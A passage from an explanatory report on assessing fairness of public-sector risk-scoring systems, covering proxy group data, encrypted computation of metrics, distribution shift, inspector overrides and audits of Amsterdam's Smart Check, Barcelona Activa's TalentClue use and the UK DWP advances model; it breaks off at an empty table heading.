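The office could reverse the calculation if it knew a and b, but to estimate them it would need to know the real group of at least a sample of applicants. The formula also assumes that the software flags people whose group was guessed wrongly as often as everyone else in their real group. Suppose the method recognises everyone in group B but misses 200 of the 1,000 people in group A, who live in mixed neighbourhoods where the software flags fewer people. If it flags 30% of those 200 and 55% of the other 800,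 the measured gap is 29 points, which is larger than the real gap. Zaccour and colleagues cite earlier research that found such proxies unreliable for measuring disparities.

A file of guessed ethnic origins very likely needs the same legal basis under Article 9 of the GDPR as a file of real ones, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the article also covers data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly.

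### Calculating on encrypted data

With multi-party computation, two organisations can calculate a fairness metric together without either seeing which protected group anyone belongs to. He et al. worked with lawyers and with staff of the Spanish job site InfoJobs to design such a system for hiring.

After learning the result of their application, candidates go to a page run by an independent third party, where they can choose to state their group. The third party turns the answer into a number and uses a random number to split it into two shares. For example, if 1 means the candidate belongs to the group and the random number is 7,391, the employer gets 7,392 and the third party keeps −7,391. The two shares add up to 1, but neither reveals anything about the answer alone. The third party then deletes the original answer and the random number.

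To count how many members of the group got an interview, the employer could add up its shares for everyone interviewed, and the third party could do the same. The sum of the two totals is the count, and nobody has looked up an individual's answer. The real protocol needs more steps to handle several groups and their combinations. It also creates dummy shares for candidates who don't answer, so the employer can't tell who took part.

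The design depends on the two organisations following the protocol and not pooling their shares. People should also find it easier to refuse consent, since the employer doesn't collect the data and has already made its decision. He and colleagues leave open how the result affects people's willingness to answer, and who would qualify as a trusted third party.

On artificial data sets of 10 to 10,000 candidates, the encrypted results matched ordinary calculations to about one part in a billion. The team then ran the system on 1,778,532 real applications from 687,638 candidates for 8,429 job offers, which took about 46 minutes. A data scientist spent about five months building the system, mostly connecting and preparing the data. Users had more difficulty interpreting the results than the team had calculating them, and without agreed thresholds, the system was of limited use for automatic alerts.

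The study is good evidence that the calculation can handle a large employer's data. It's weaker evidence that the whole arrangement would work, because the company simulated the third party itself and used only age and gender, which candidates had already volunteered and Article 9 doesn't cover. The study didn't test whether enough candidates would give a third party their ethnic origin or religion.

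The third party in this design relies on consent, so it doesn't need Article 4a. If the benefits office already held sensitive data under Article 4a, it would have to consider whether sending someone an unreadable share counts as transmitting the data, which the regulation doesn't specify.

### Access to the system

Even with perfect group data, the office also needs the software's output for the same people. It has that output once it starts using the software, but until then it depends on the provider to run a trial or supply results for each group.

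Counts of correct and incorrect predictions can be enough for a first check. Zaccour and colleagues describe how, in 2021, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only confusion matrices to investigate the tax administration's fraud detection for childcare allowances. The institute couldn't query the model or see the data behind its predictions, but the matrices still served as evidence of indirect discrimination.

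A provider that worries about exposing individuals can add random noise to each count, which is called differential privacy. In simulations by Zaccour and colleagues, samples of more than 5,000 people gave reliable results even when the noise typically changed a count by about 20. With 1,000 people, the typical change had to be closer to 2. The office should ask for the sample size and the amount of noise, because it can't judge the figures without them.

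The office needs complete individual records, not just counts, to investigate why a gap exists or to try another threshold. When Zaccour and colleagues left out some of a model's inputs before running it, the measured gaps became unreliable. For a model of health insurance coverage, removing just two or three of the least important of its 19 inputs was enough to cause this. Missing inputs made large gaps look smaller. An office that tests a provider's model on its own records should therefore ask for the full list of inputs first.

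The AI Act gives deployers no general right to technical access. A company that puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, gets more access because it becomes the new provider. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must tell it about known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing. Equality bodies are also better placed than deployers because the amended Article 77 lets them obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which can request it from the provider. The benefits office has to negotiate for access and may end up lacking information from its vendor, as Barcelona's employment service did.

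The ban on sharing makes this harder, because the provider has the model and the office has the sensitive data. The simplest solution is to run the provider's software on the office's computers, so that the office shares only the counts. The office could write this into the purchase contract, along with a right to test new versions before they go live.

### The privacy objections

The strongest reason for keeping sensitive data out of government files is that a later government or a thief could misuse them. Dutch population registers recorded religion before the Second World War, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews. Pseudonymisation and quick deletion reduce this danger, but they depend on the competence of the office that holds the data. Splitting the data or leaving them with a statistics office offers better protection, because the benefits office never builds a list of who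 belongs to which group.

In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, asked for the proposed Article 4a to be limited to cases where the risk from bias is sufficiently serious. Reed Smith notes in *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI* that they also accepted that undetected bias is itself a risk to people. The adopted text partly addresses their concern by requiring strict necessity and, for deployers, a likely harm of a listed kind. But it still covers every AI system, so authorities will have to decide in practice how serious a possible bias must be.

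Another worry is that an office will find new uses for the data, such as improving its fraud score. Article 4a prohibits this, but an applicant cannot easily check. People may also find the questions intrusive, and He and colleagues report that employers fear losing candidates' trust by asking. Having an independent body collect the data helps with both problems, but it requires more administration and probably results in some missing answers.

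Software can treat groups differently even if the office refuses to collect data on them. Postcodes, family size or work history can act as proxies for ethnic origin, for example, and without the data the office won't know it is happening. That seems a good enough reason to collect the data under strict conditions when a score can stop someone's benefits, but a poor one when the software only sorts incoming mail.

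## Which test results still hold once the system is in use?

Even if the benefits office solves its data problems, it will know the software's selection rates, error rates and calibration for each group only on past applications. Once the software is in use, the applicants or the share of false claims may differ from those in the test data, which is called distribution shift. Inspectors may also act on flags differently for different groups, and the office's own decisions can change the data it collects later.

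### When base rates change

In the earlier example, the base rates were 40% in group A and 20% in group B, and 60% of flags were correct in both groups. Suppose a campaign against fraud lowers both base rates to 10%, while the software flags the same shares of false and correct claims within each group as before.

| | A, before | A, after | B, before | B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 10% | 20% | 10% |
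| True positive rate | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 33.3% | 33.3% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 37.5% | 25% | 18.8% |
| Flags that are correct | 60% | 20% | 60% | 40% |

Of 1,000 applicants in group A, 100 now make false claims and 900 correct ones. The software flags 75 of the false claims and 300 of the correct ones, so only 75 of the 375 flagged claims are false. Predictive parity no longer holds, even though the software hasn't changed.

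This is because a flag was always weaker evidence of a false claim in group A. A flag multiplies the odds that a claim is false by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which is 2.25 in group A and 6 in group B. Before the campaign, group A's higher base rate of false claims happened to make up for the difference. A calibrated score would have the same problem. If a score of 60 used to mean a 60% risk in both groups, it would now mean 20% in group A and 40% in group B.

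Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, proved that equalised odds survives any change of this kind. Demographic parity generally doesn't, because a group's selection rate depends on its base rate p:

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

The two groups' selection rates can be equal both before and after such a change only if the system's flags carry no information or the groups' base rates moved in one particular ratio. With the error rates above, group A's base rate would have to move three points for every two points in group B, which would be a coincidence.

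All of this assumes that, within each group, false claims look the same to the software as before, and so do correct ones. That is plausible if a recession leads more people to make the usual kinds of false claim, but not if people learn a new way to cheat.

The office can't check this assumption before release, but it can do a partial check soon afterwards. Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the new base rate that doesn't require any investigations:

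p = (selection rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For group A this is (37.5 − 33.3) / (75 − 33.3), or 10%. If the selection rate had fallen to 30%, the formula would give a base rate of −8%, which is impossible, so the office would know that something else had changed. A plausible answer is less informative, because the formula can also give a plausible answer when the assumption is false.

### When the mix of applicants changes

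Another kind of shift occurs when more people of one type apply but the risk for each type stays the same. Suppose that in group A, 80% of applications with missing documents are false and 20% of those with complete documents are false, and the software scores them 80 and 20. The test data contain 500 applications of each type. At a threshold of 70, the software flags 400 of the 500 false applications and 100 of the 500 correct ones, so its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 20%.

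Then the office improves its instructions, and only 200 of the next 1,000 applications have missing documents. The true positive rate falls to 50% (160 out of 320) and the false positive rate to 6% (40 out of 680). The selection rate falls from 50% to 20%. If nothing similar happens in group B, rates that were equal in the test will become unequal in use. In an example with German data in *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift* (2020), two methods equalised the true positive rates of women and men on the original data but left a gap after the mix of people changed.

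The score is still calibrated in use, because 80% of the applications scoring 80 are false, as in the test. But it stays calibrated only if it captures the risk that the applicant's details reveal. Software that ignored the documents and gave every application a 50 would have been calibrated in the test, where half the applications were false. In use, only 32% would be false, so a score of 50 would be too high.

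A stricter test called multicalibration reduces this danger by requiring the score to be calibrated within many overlapping subgroups, such as applicants with missing documents. According to *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024), a multicalibrated score stays calibrated when the mix of applicants changes, provided the subgroups are varied enough to describe the change. The guarantee is weaker for rare subgroups. In a related result for predicted quantiles, *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) divides the error allowed in the test by the subgroup's share of the test data. If a subgroup made up 5% of the test data but everyone scored once the system was in use belonged to it, the permitted error would be 20 times as large as in the test.

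The table shows what happens to each criterion when only one thing changes.

| What changes | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Calibration | Predictive parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The size of each group | Holds | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Base rates, while false and correct claims each look the same as before | Can fail | Holds | Can fail | Can fail |
| The mix of applicants within a group, while each type's risk stays the same | Can fail | Can fail | Holds if the score captures the risk | Can fail |
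| The risk for each type of applicant, while the mix stays the same | Holds | Can fail | Can fail | Can fail |

An assessor can compare the size of each group and the mix of applicants with the provider's test data as soon as the office has current applications. The assessor needs outcomes to check whether the risks have changed, so the office would have to investigate a sample of applications.

### Which changes to expect

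In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022), Chen, Raab and colleagues looked for both kinds of shift in US census data on 1.6 million people, where the task was to predict who earned more than $50,000. The mix of people changed far more than the outcome did between states, but the outcome changed more within a state between 2014 and 2018. This suggests a provider should worry most about error rates when it sells its product in a new place, and about predictive parity and calibration when a customer keeps using it for years. But this is one dataset about income, and fraud may behave differently.

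Real changes often involve several differences at once. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) trained a model to recognise skin conditions on 12,024 cases from two US states. The largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points on US test cases and 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The Colombian patients were older, some skin conditions were more or less common than in the US among patients of the same age and sex, and the images differed. None of the requirements that would have guaranteed that a metric transferred were met.

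The team found these differences with a statistical test that compares each variable in the two places after adjusting for that variable's causes. A hospital or benefits office could use the same approach if it had a small set of its own cases with known outcomes and a reasonable idea of which variables cause which.

### Limits on how far a metric can move

An assessor who can't predict a change may still be able to calculate the most it could worsen a fairness metric. Chen and colleagues proved an upper limit for demographic parity when only base rates change. The gap in selection rates between two groups can grow by at most the sum, over both groups, of the change in the group's base rate times the difference between its true and false positive rates.

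In the first example, this difference is 41.7 points in group A and 62.5 points in group B. If neither base rate moves by more than 5 points, the gap can grow by at most 0.05 × 41.7 + 0.05 × 62.5, or 5.2 points. The office could therefore write in its assessment that the 25-point gap should stay below about 30 points. Awkwardly, the limit is looser for a more accurate system.

The limit does not account for the direction of the changes, so it is too high when both groups' selection rates rise or fall together. On the census data, it overestimated how much the gap grew over time, but was of the right order of magnitude. A similar limit for changes in the mix of people was useful only at some thresholds.

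*From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) takes a more general approach. Its method finds the largest gap among all the populations that could result from changing people's details by a limited amount. People close to the threshold matter most, because a small change can move them across it. If 1% of applicants are that close, and the smaller of the two groups being compared makes up 10% of all applicants, the gap could be up to 10 percentage points larger than the measured one. In 10,000 trials with samples of 1,000 credit records, the worst-case estimate usually exceeded the gap in the full data, as it should.

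The method holds group sizes and base rates fixed, so it wouldn't cover the effects of the anti-fraud campaign. Both methods also require the assessor to decide how large a change is plausible, and the limit is unreliable if that guess is too low. Past data can help, for example by showing how much base rates have changed from year to year.

### What staff do with the flags

So far we have assumed that every flag leads to an investigation. In most offices, a person decides whether to act on a flag, and that decision determines what happens to the applicant. If inspectors investigate only flagged applications, an honest applicant's chance of being investigated is the software's false positive rate multiplied by the share of wrongly flagged applications that they investigate.

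Suppose the false positive rates are still 33.3% in group A and 12.5% in group B, and inspectors pursue 90% of wrong flags in group A and 50% in group B. They investigate 30% of honest applicants in group A and 6.3% in group B, so the ratio between the groups grows from 2.7 to 4.8. If they pursue half of the wrong flags in group A and all of them in group B, the rates are 16.7% and 12.5%, and most of the disparity disappears.

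People who can override a risk score have reduced racial disparities in some cases and increased them in others. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect see a risk score but make the decision themselves. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) analysed four years of their work. Following the score alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and the staff's decisions reduced it to 9 points. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges in Kentucky were more likely to override a recommendation against cash bail for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

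The office could estimate how its inspectors will behave before launch by giving them past applications with flags attached. Inspectors may be more careful in a trial, though, and their habits can change with the workload. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that frequent, non-specific alerts lead clinicians to override or switch off decision support. If four in five flags in group A are wrong, inspectors may start ignoring the correct ones too.

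The office should record each override and the reason for it. In *Applied and Filtered*, an audit of Barcelona's employment service, Galdón-Clavell (2026) found that the gap between women and men fell from 6.5 to 1.3 points over five years. It is hard to tell why, because the service kept no record of why its analysts shortlisted people.

### How decisions change later data

The results of investigations become training data for the next version of the software. Suppose 10% of claims are false in both groups, and the office investigates 500 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 250 of 1,000 in group B, chosen at random. It finds 50 false claims in group A and 25 in group B. If it records every unchecked claim as correct, group A appears to have twice the base rate of group B. A model trained on those records will tend to flag group A more often, and the next round of investigations will seem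 to confirm its predictions.

A hospital nurse who is worried about a patient may check vital signs more often. If a model uses frequent checks to predict danger, its prediction partly reflects the nurse's existing suspicion. An alert that leads to more checks can then raise the patient's score again.

Decisions can also change people's circumstances, which a test on past data doesn't measure. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) modelled a bank that lends to two groups. In their simulation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A loan therefore raises a person's score on average only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. The bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it needs the chance of repayment to be at least 80% to avoid losing money on average.

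Here is an invented protected group of 100 people with these values:

| Chance of repaying | People | Average change in credit score after a loan |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | +52.5 |
| 75% | 20 | +18.75 |
| 50% | 60 | −37.5 |

Without a fairness requirement, the bank lends only to the 20 safest borrowers in the protected group, which raises the group's average score by 10.5 points. Lending to the next 20 as well would raise it by 14.25 points, so moving moderately towards equal selection rates helps the group. But suppose 80% of a much larger second group are safe borrowers. If the law requires equal selection rates, the bank earns more by lending to 80% of both groups than by turning away good customers in the larger one. It then makes 40 loans to people in the protected group who have only a 50% chance of repaying, and the group's average score falls by 0.75 points overall.

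Liu and colleagues found this kind of harm in a simulation based on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. Equal selection rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal true positive rates had about the same effect as imposing no fairness requirement on the bank. When a default cost the bank ten times what it earned on a repaid loan, neither criterion caused a decline, because the bank lent more cautiously. In other settings of the model, however, equal true positive rates cause harm where equal selection rates help.

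This is a strong argument against assuming that demographic parity helps the group it is meant to protect, but weaker evidence about what would happen at a real bank. The gains and penalties were assumptions, and the model covers a single round of lending and treats a refused loan as having no effect on the applicant. A change in credit score also doesn't show what the borrower did with the money. If the bank underestimates how many people in the protected group will repay, a fairness criterion is more likely to help that group.

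Later research treats this as one case of performative prediction, in which predictions change the outcomes they forecast. *Performative Prediction* (2023) cites work showing that such effects can amplify biases in a dataset. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) offers a method that limits delayed harm with high confidence, without needing a model of how the harm arises. To use it, the bank must collect data on how earlier applicants fared after its decisions, and old data may no longer reflect how loans affect people. A bank using a system for the first time has no such data, so in its assessment it can only describe the possible effects and plan to measure them.

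### What happened to clinical models over time

Hospitals provide some of the best evidence on how fairness metrics change, because they record outcomes for every patient. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2013 data to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery at US veterans' hospitals. They checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The data covered 1.74 million operations, including those from the training year.

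In all three models, the gap between women's and men's false positive rates grew. In the pneumonia model, the false positive rate also rose faster for Black patients than for white patients. These rates would have stayed the same if only base rates had changed, so the assumption that would preserve equalised odds evidently failed. Calibration gaps between Black and white patients were mostly stable. The pneumonia model's calibration gap between women and men narrowed, but only because its predictions for men got worse.

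The team also tested versions of the models that they recalibrated whenever overall calibration deteriorated, two to six times per model. Recalibration brought the sex gap in false positive rates back close to its original level in the readmission model, reduced its growth in the death model and made no difference in the pneumonia model. It also improved the pneumonia model's calibration more for men than for women, so the calibration gap in later years was larger than it would have been without the updates. About nine in ten patients were men, so an update can easily improve the overall figures while doing little for women. A deployer should repeat the group comparisons after every update, even one that improves overall performance.

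Davis and colleagues ran their models on past records, so no doctor acted on the predictions, and the study measures distribution shift without the effects of human discretion or feedback. Studies of models in use tend to be shorter. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that performance in each patient group closely followed the group's rate of sepsis, with no other major differences between groups. This fits the arithmetic above, at least for the share of alerts that are correct.

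A fairness check on a system in use can look more reassuring than it is when it covers few cases. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model that warns of critical deterioration in a children's intensive care unit. The model caught 83% of these events in white patients and 57% in Black patients. The study reported no significant difference (p = 0.07) and concluded that the model was fair across groups. But the 95% interval for Black patients ran from 33% to 81%, so the data are compatible with anything from near-equality to a very large gap.

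Automatic alarms also need local testing. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested a method that adds up small changes in a fairness gap and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. In their simulations, false alarms and missed changes depended much more on the set of simulated patients than on the disease. A limit that worked for one set failed on another, so a hospital or benefits office that copies a provider's alarm settings may get constant false alarms or no alarms at all.

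## What have studies of systems in use found?

Amsterdam built a model, Smart Check, that scored welfare applications to decide which ones needed an investigation. The city checked it for bias on past applications and then in a live pilot, where the gaps between groups reversed. Barcelona's employment service and the UK's benefits ministry have also let outsiders see figures for each group from real decisions, although both sets lacked important data.

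### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam caseworkers check every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to an investigator, who can request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworkers' first check. It hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those investigations.

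The technical details come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the methodology behind an investigation by journalists. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which is designed to show how each input affects the score. It had 15 inputs, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator.

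The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", because staff had already singled out the people involved. In ordinary practice, caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had applied the label more readily to people without Dutch nationality, the model could have learned to do the same.

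The city chose as its fairness metric the share of everyone in a group who were wrongly flagged. The false positive rate instead divides the number wrongly flagged by the number of people in the group whose applications didn't need investigating. The city reasoned that a needless investigation is harmful, so each group should bear an equal share of the burden. It also considered comparing the share of each group's flags that were wrong, but decided that this measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

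The chosen metric is also more practical, because the city could calculate it by checking only the flagged applications and counting the applicants from each group. To calculate a false positive rate, it would also have had to find out how many unflagged applications were in order.

For the original model, the choice of metric made a large difference:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Non-Dutch / Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
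| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.53 |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.29 |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.70 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.84 |

Non-Dutch applicants were worse off on the first three metrics, and Dutch applicants on the last. The base rates can be calculated from the second and third rows. Wrongly flagged applicants made up 13.7% of all Dutch applicants and 25.9% of Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate. So 13.7/25.9, or 53%, of Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, and their base rate was about 47%. The same calculation for non-Dutch applicants gives 17.7/43.9, or 40%, and a base rate of about 60%.

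With these base rates, the city could have met its own criterion exactly, with the same number of wrong flags per 1,000 applicants in each group, and non-Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate would still have been about 1.3 times as likely to be flagged as their Dutch counterparts. This is because a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. The ratio is closer to 1 when few applications have problems. With base rates of 7% and 10%, it would be only 1.03. Both base rates in the table are far above the 7% of applications that caseworkers normally flagged, so the table probably describes a selected set of applications.

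By Chouldechova's formula, base rates of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants would alone make the false positive rate 1.67 times as high for non-Dutch applicants, close to the actual ratio of 1.70. Whether that justifies the gap depends on the labels. If they were accurate, the city could hardly have closed the gap without giving up another kind of equality or building a better model. If caseworkers had labelled non-Dutch people unfairly, part of the difference in base rates came from the labelling.

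### Correcting the model

In May 2022, the city ran the model on about 11 months of recent applications. Experts then re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch nationality were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch nationals, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

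The city also measured its caseworkers in the same way, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers had the opposite tendency, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Measuring the model alone would have shown that it was biased, but the comparison also showed that it was worse overall than the existing process.

To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western applicants have the label "investigation worthy". If each labelled Western case counts 1.25 times and each labelled non-Western case 0.83 times, both groups have the equivalent of 50 labelled cases. Cases without the label get the opposite adjustment, so nationality no longer predicts the label. Amsterdam adjusted its cases in the same directions, which almost eliminated the gap between Western and non-Western applicants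 on the test data.

The city did not try to correct the other gaps, and some of them grew. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened. So did the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in calling this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed. But reweighting adds no information about applicants, so a trade-off was likely here.

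Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned that the correction might not help people who belong to more than one group, such as women with a migration background. The Participation Council, an advisory body that included benefit recipients, had already asked the city to drop the project, arguing that using an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

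In spring 2023, the City of Amsterdam described the model in the Dutch government's public register of algorithms, under a title automatically translated as *Researchworthiness*. In the entry, the city claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on "almost all sensitive characteristics". It lists a data protection impact assessment and a human rights impact assessment among its precautions.

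That claim was defensible for the test data, since the city had compared the corrected model with its caseworkers. But the entry includes no metric or figures, so readers couldn't tell which kind of equality the city had achieved or on how many cases. The city last edited the entry in September 2025, long after the pilot's results had contradicted the claim. The entry now lists the model as out of use, but it still contains the original claim and omits those results.

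### The pilot and its reversal

The pilot ran for about three months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. This time, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be. Most of the other gaps the city measured also reversed. The model led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

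Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. The team wanted another year to improve the model, but the project's manager said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

The city had not yet decided how certain it needed to be that its algorithms were free of bias. In the City of Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), an October letter to its audit office, the executive agreed to discuss with the city council how far it could rule out such bias. It planned to do so in the first half of 2024, once it had the pilot's results. Unequal treatment continued after the pilot stopped, because the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, wrongly flagged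 women and Dutch nationals more often.

Nobody has established why the gaps reversed. The threshold was probably too low, because the model was trained on cases in which more than half deserved investigation and then used to score ordinary applicants. A low threshold would explain the extra investigations and could also have affected the gaps, since a gap can change direction when the threshold moves, as it did when Gaebler and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on teaching applications. But Lighthouse Reports considers the reversal harder to explain than the number of flags.

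The reweighting may have overcorrected. If the original gap was partly a peculiarity of the test data, weights that removed it there would create the opposite gap among new applicants. This fits the reversal for nationality, but it explains the reversal between women and men less well, because the city didn't reweight by sex.

Another possibility is that investigators cleared women and Dutch applicants more readily. That would raise recorded false positives for these groups whether a caseworker or the model had flagged them. Both the caseworkers' record and the pilot show this pattern. The earlier test doesn't, but the people checking flags in that test were re-examining old applications and knew their findings would have no consequences.

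Chance could also account for some of the 22% difference. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 16.5% of women and 13.5% of men, a ratio of 1.22. The 95% margin of error on that 3-point gap would be about 3.5 points, so the true gap could be zero. If the rates were 33% and 27%, the ratio would be the same, but the gap would be 6 points with a margin of 4.5, and chance would be a less likely explanation. We can't tell which case applies from the 22% figure alone.

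The way a team splits its data can also affect fairness results. openresearch.amsterdam's *Analyzing Bias in Machine Learning* reports that the average gap in one model's false positive ratios fell from 0.40 to 0.16 when the team shuffled old and new cases together before choosing a test set. The team had suspected that its original test set contained the wrong mix of cases. But shuffling also hides any change over time, which an assessor needs to know about before a model is used on new applicants.

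EU data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records with the journalists. As Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes, they instead sent their tests to city staff, who ran them and returned only totals. This allowed an outside check, but the city couldn't reproduce its own split between training and test data. Some of its results for the reweighted model also differed from its earlier bias report by more than rounding, although the conclusions were the same. The published accounts disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications during the pilot, which the city needed in order to know what the model had missed.

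The city could have detected some of the problems before the pilot. It could have seen that the threshold was too low by running the model on current applications and counting the flags. The gap for parents was already in the test data, but the city later confirmed that it hadn't looked at whether applicants had children. The reversal would have been much harder to predict. A longer trial without consequences might have revealed it if investigators judged applications as they would in real cases.

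### Barcelona's employment service

Barcelona Activa, the city's employment service, finds candidates for employers using a commercial platform called TalentClue. Galdón-Clavell audited about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Unlike the tests of Smart Check, this audit followed the whole process, which has seven stages:

1. An employer submits a vacancy.
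2. The service assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into search terms.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue.
5. The platform returns matching profiles.
6. The analyst chooses a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides.

Judged by who got hired, the process looked fair to women. They made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.93, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The shortlists were less equal:

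| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women did about as well as men for low-paid and part-time jobs, and worse for the others. The overall count of hires doesn't show this because it counts a part-time job at €14,000 the same as a full-time one at €25,000. The average minimum salary was €1,147 lower for vacancies matched with women than for those matched with men, and it was also lower in 15 of 20 sectors. In real estate and architecture, women were 27% of the matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted. In healthcare, their share rose by 4.9 percentage points.

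The parity in hiring is also the least reliable result, because Barcelona Activa doesn't systematically find out what employers do with its shortlists. The shortlisting figures are more reliable, but they probably leave out many vacancies. Men's overall shortlisting rate was 11.89%, which is higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands. This is possible only if their rate was much higher for entries outside the bands, presumably those with no recorded salary.

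About 24% of entries had no information on gender, and none had data on qualifications, skills or experience. The audit therefore can't show whether equally qualified women and men had the same chance. It also can't separate the effects of the candidate pool, the platform and the analysts. The very small p-values for the salary gaps call for some caution because the same person can appear in many entries, and the standard tests treat each entry as independent.

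The results for small groups are much weaker. Only about 10 of 285 entries for non-binary candidates were shortlisted, a rate of 3.51%, which is less than a third of the rate for men. At the men's rate, 34 would have been shortlisted. The difference is too large to be explained by chance alone, though Galdón-Clavell treats its size as uncertain.

Candidates from other EU countries were shortlisted about 57% as often as Spanish candidates, and those from outside the EU about 63% as often. Differences in language skills and recognised qualifications could explain part of this gap, but the audit had no data on them. The non-EU figures also appear to contain an error. The audit reports that 0.077% of the 242 candidates in this group were forwarded to employers, which would be less than one person.

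The gap between women's and men's shortlisting rates narrowed from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3, but the overall rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%. Halving everyone's rate would have reduced the gap to about 3.3 points without changing women's chances relative to men's. Women's relative position therefore probably improved, but by less than the change in points suggests. An assessor who tracks only the difference in rates could mistake the effect of having fewer vacancies for progress.

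Barcelona Activa could have spotted some risks on its first day with TalentClue. The platform lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and the service could have disabled those filters or recorded their use. It could also have noticed early on that its data contained nobody aged 55 or over, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The audit couldn't determine whether older people had been excluded or their records had been removed. The salary pattern could be detected only once the system was in use, because it depended on how employers, analysts and the platform interacted.

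Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, which performs audits like this one. That is a reason to be careful with the paper's recommendation of continuous monitoring supported by independent evaluators. It doesn't affect the figures, because they come from the service's own records and the audit was part of an EU-funded research project.

### The UK's model for benefit advances

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, a benefit for people with low incomes. The model refers high-risk requests to staff, who decide whether to pay. An internal analysis from February 2024 found significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department released the analysis only after a freedom of information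 request. In response to a parliamentary committee, it later promised to publish such analyses, as Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports.

The published assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers April 2024 to March 2025. It compares how often the model refers each group and how often those referrals are correct, meaning that staff refuse to pay. A value of 2 means twice the rate of the comparison group:

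| Group | Compared with | Referred | Referrals that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
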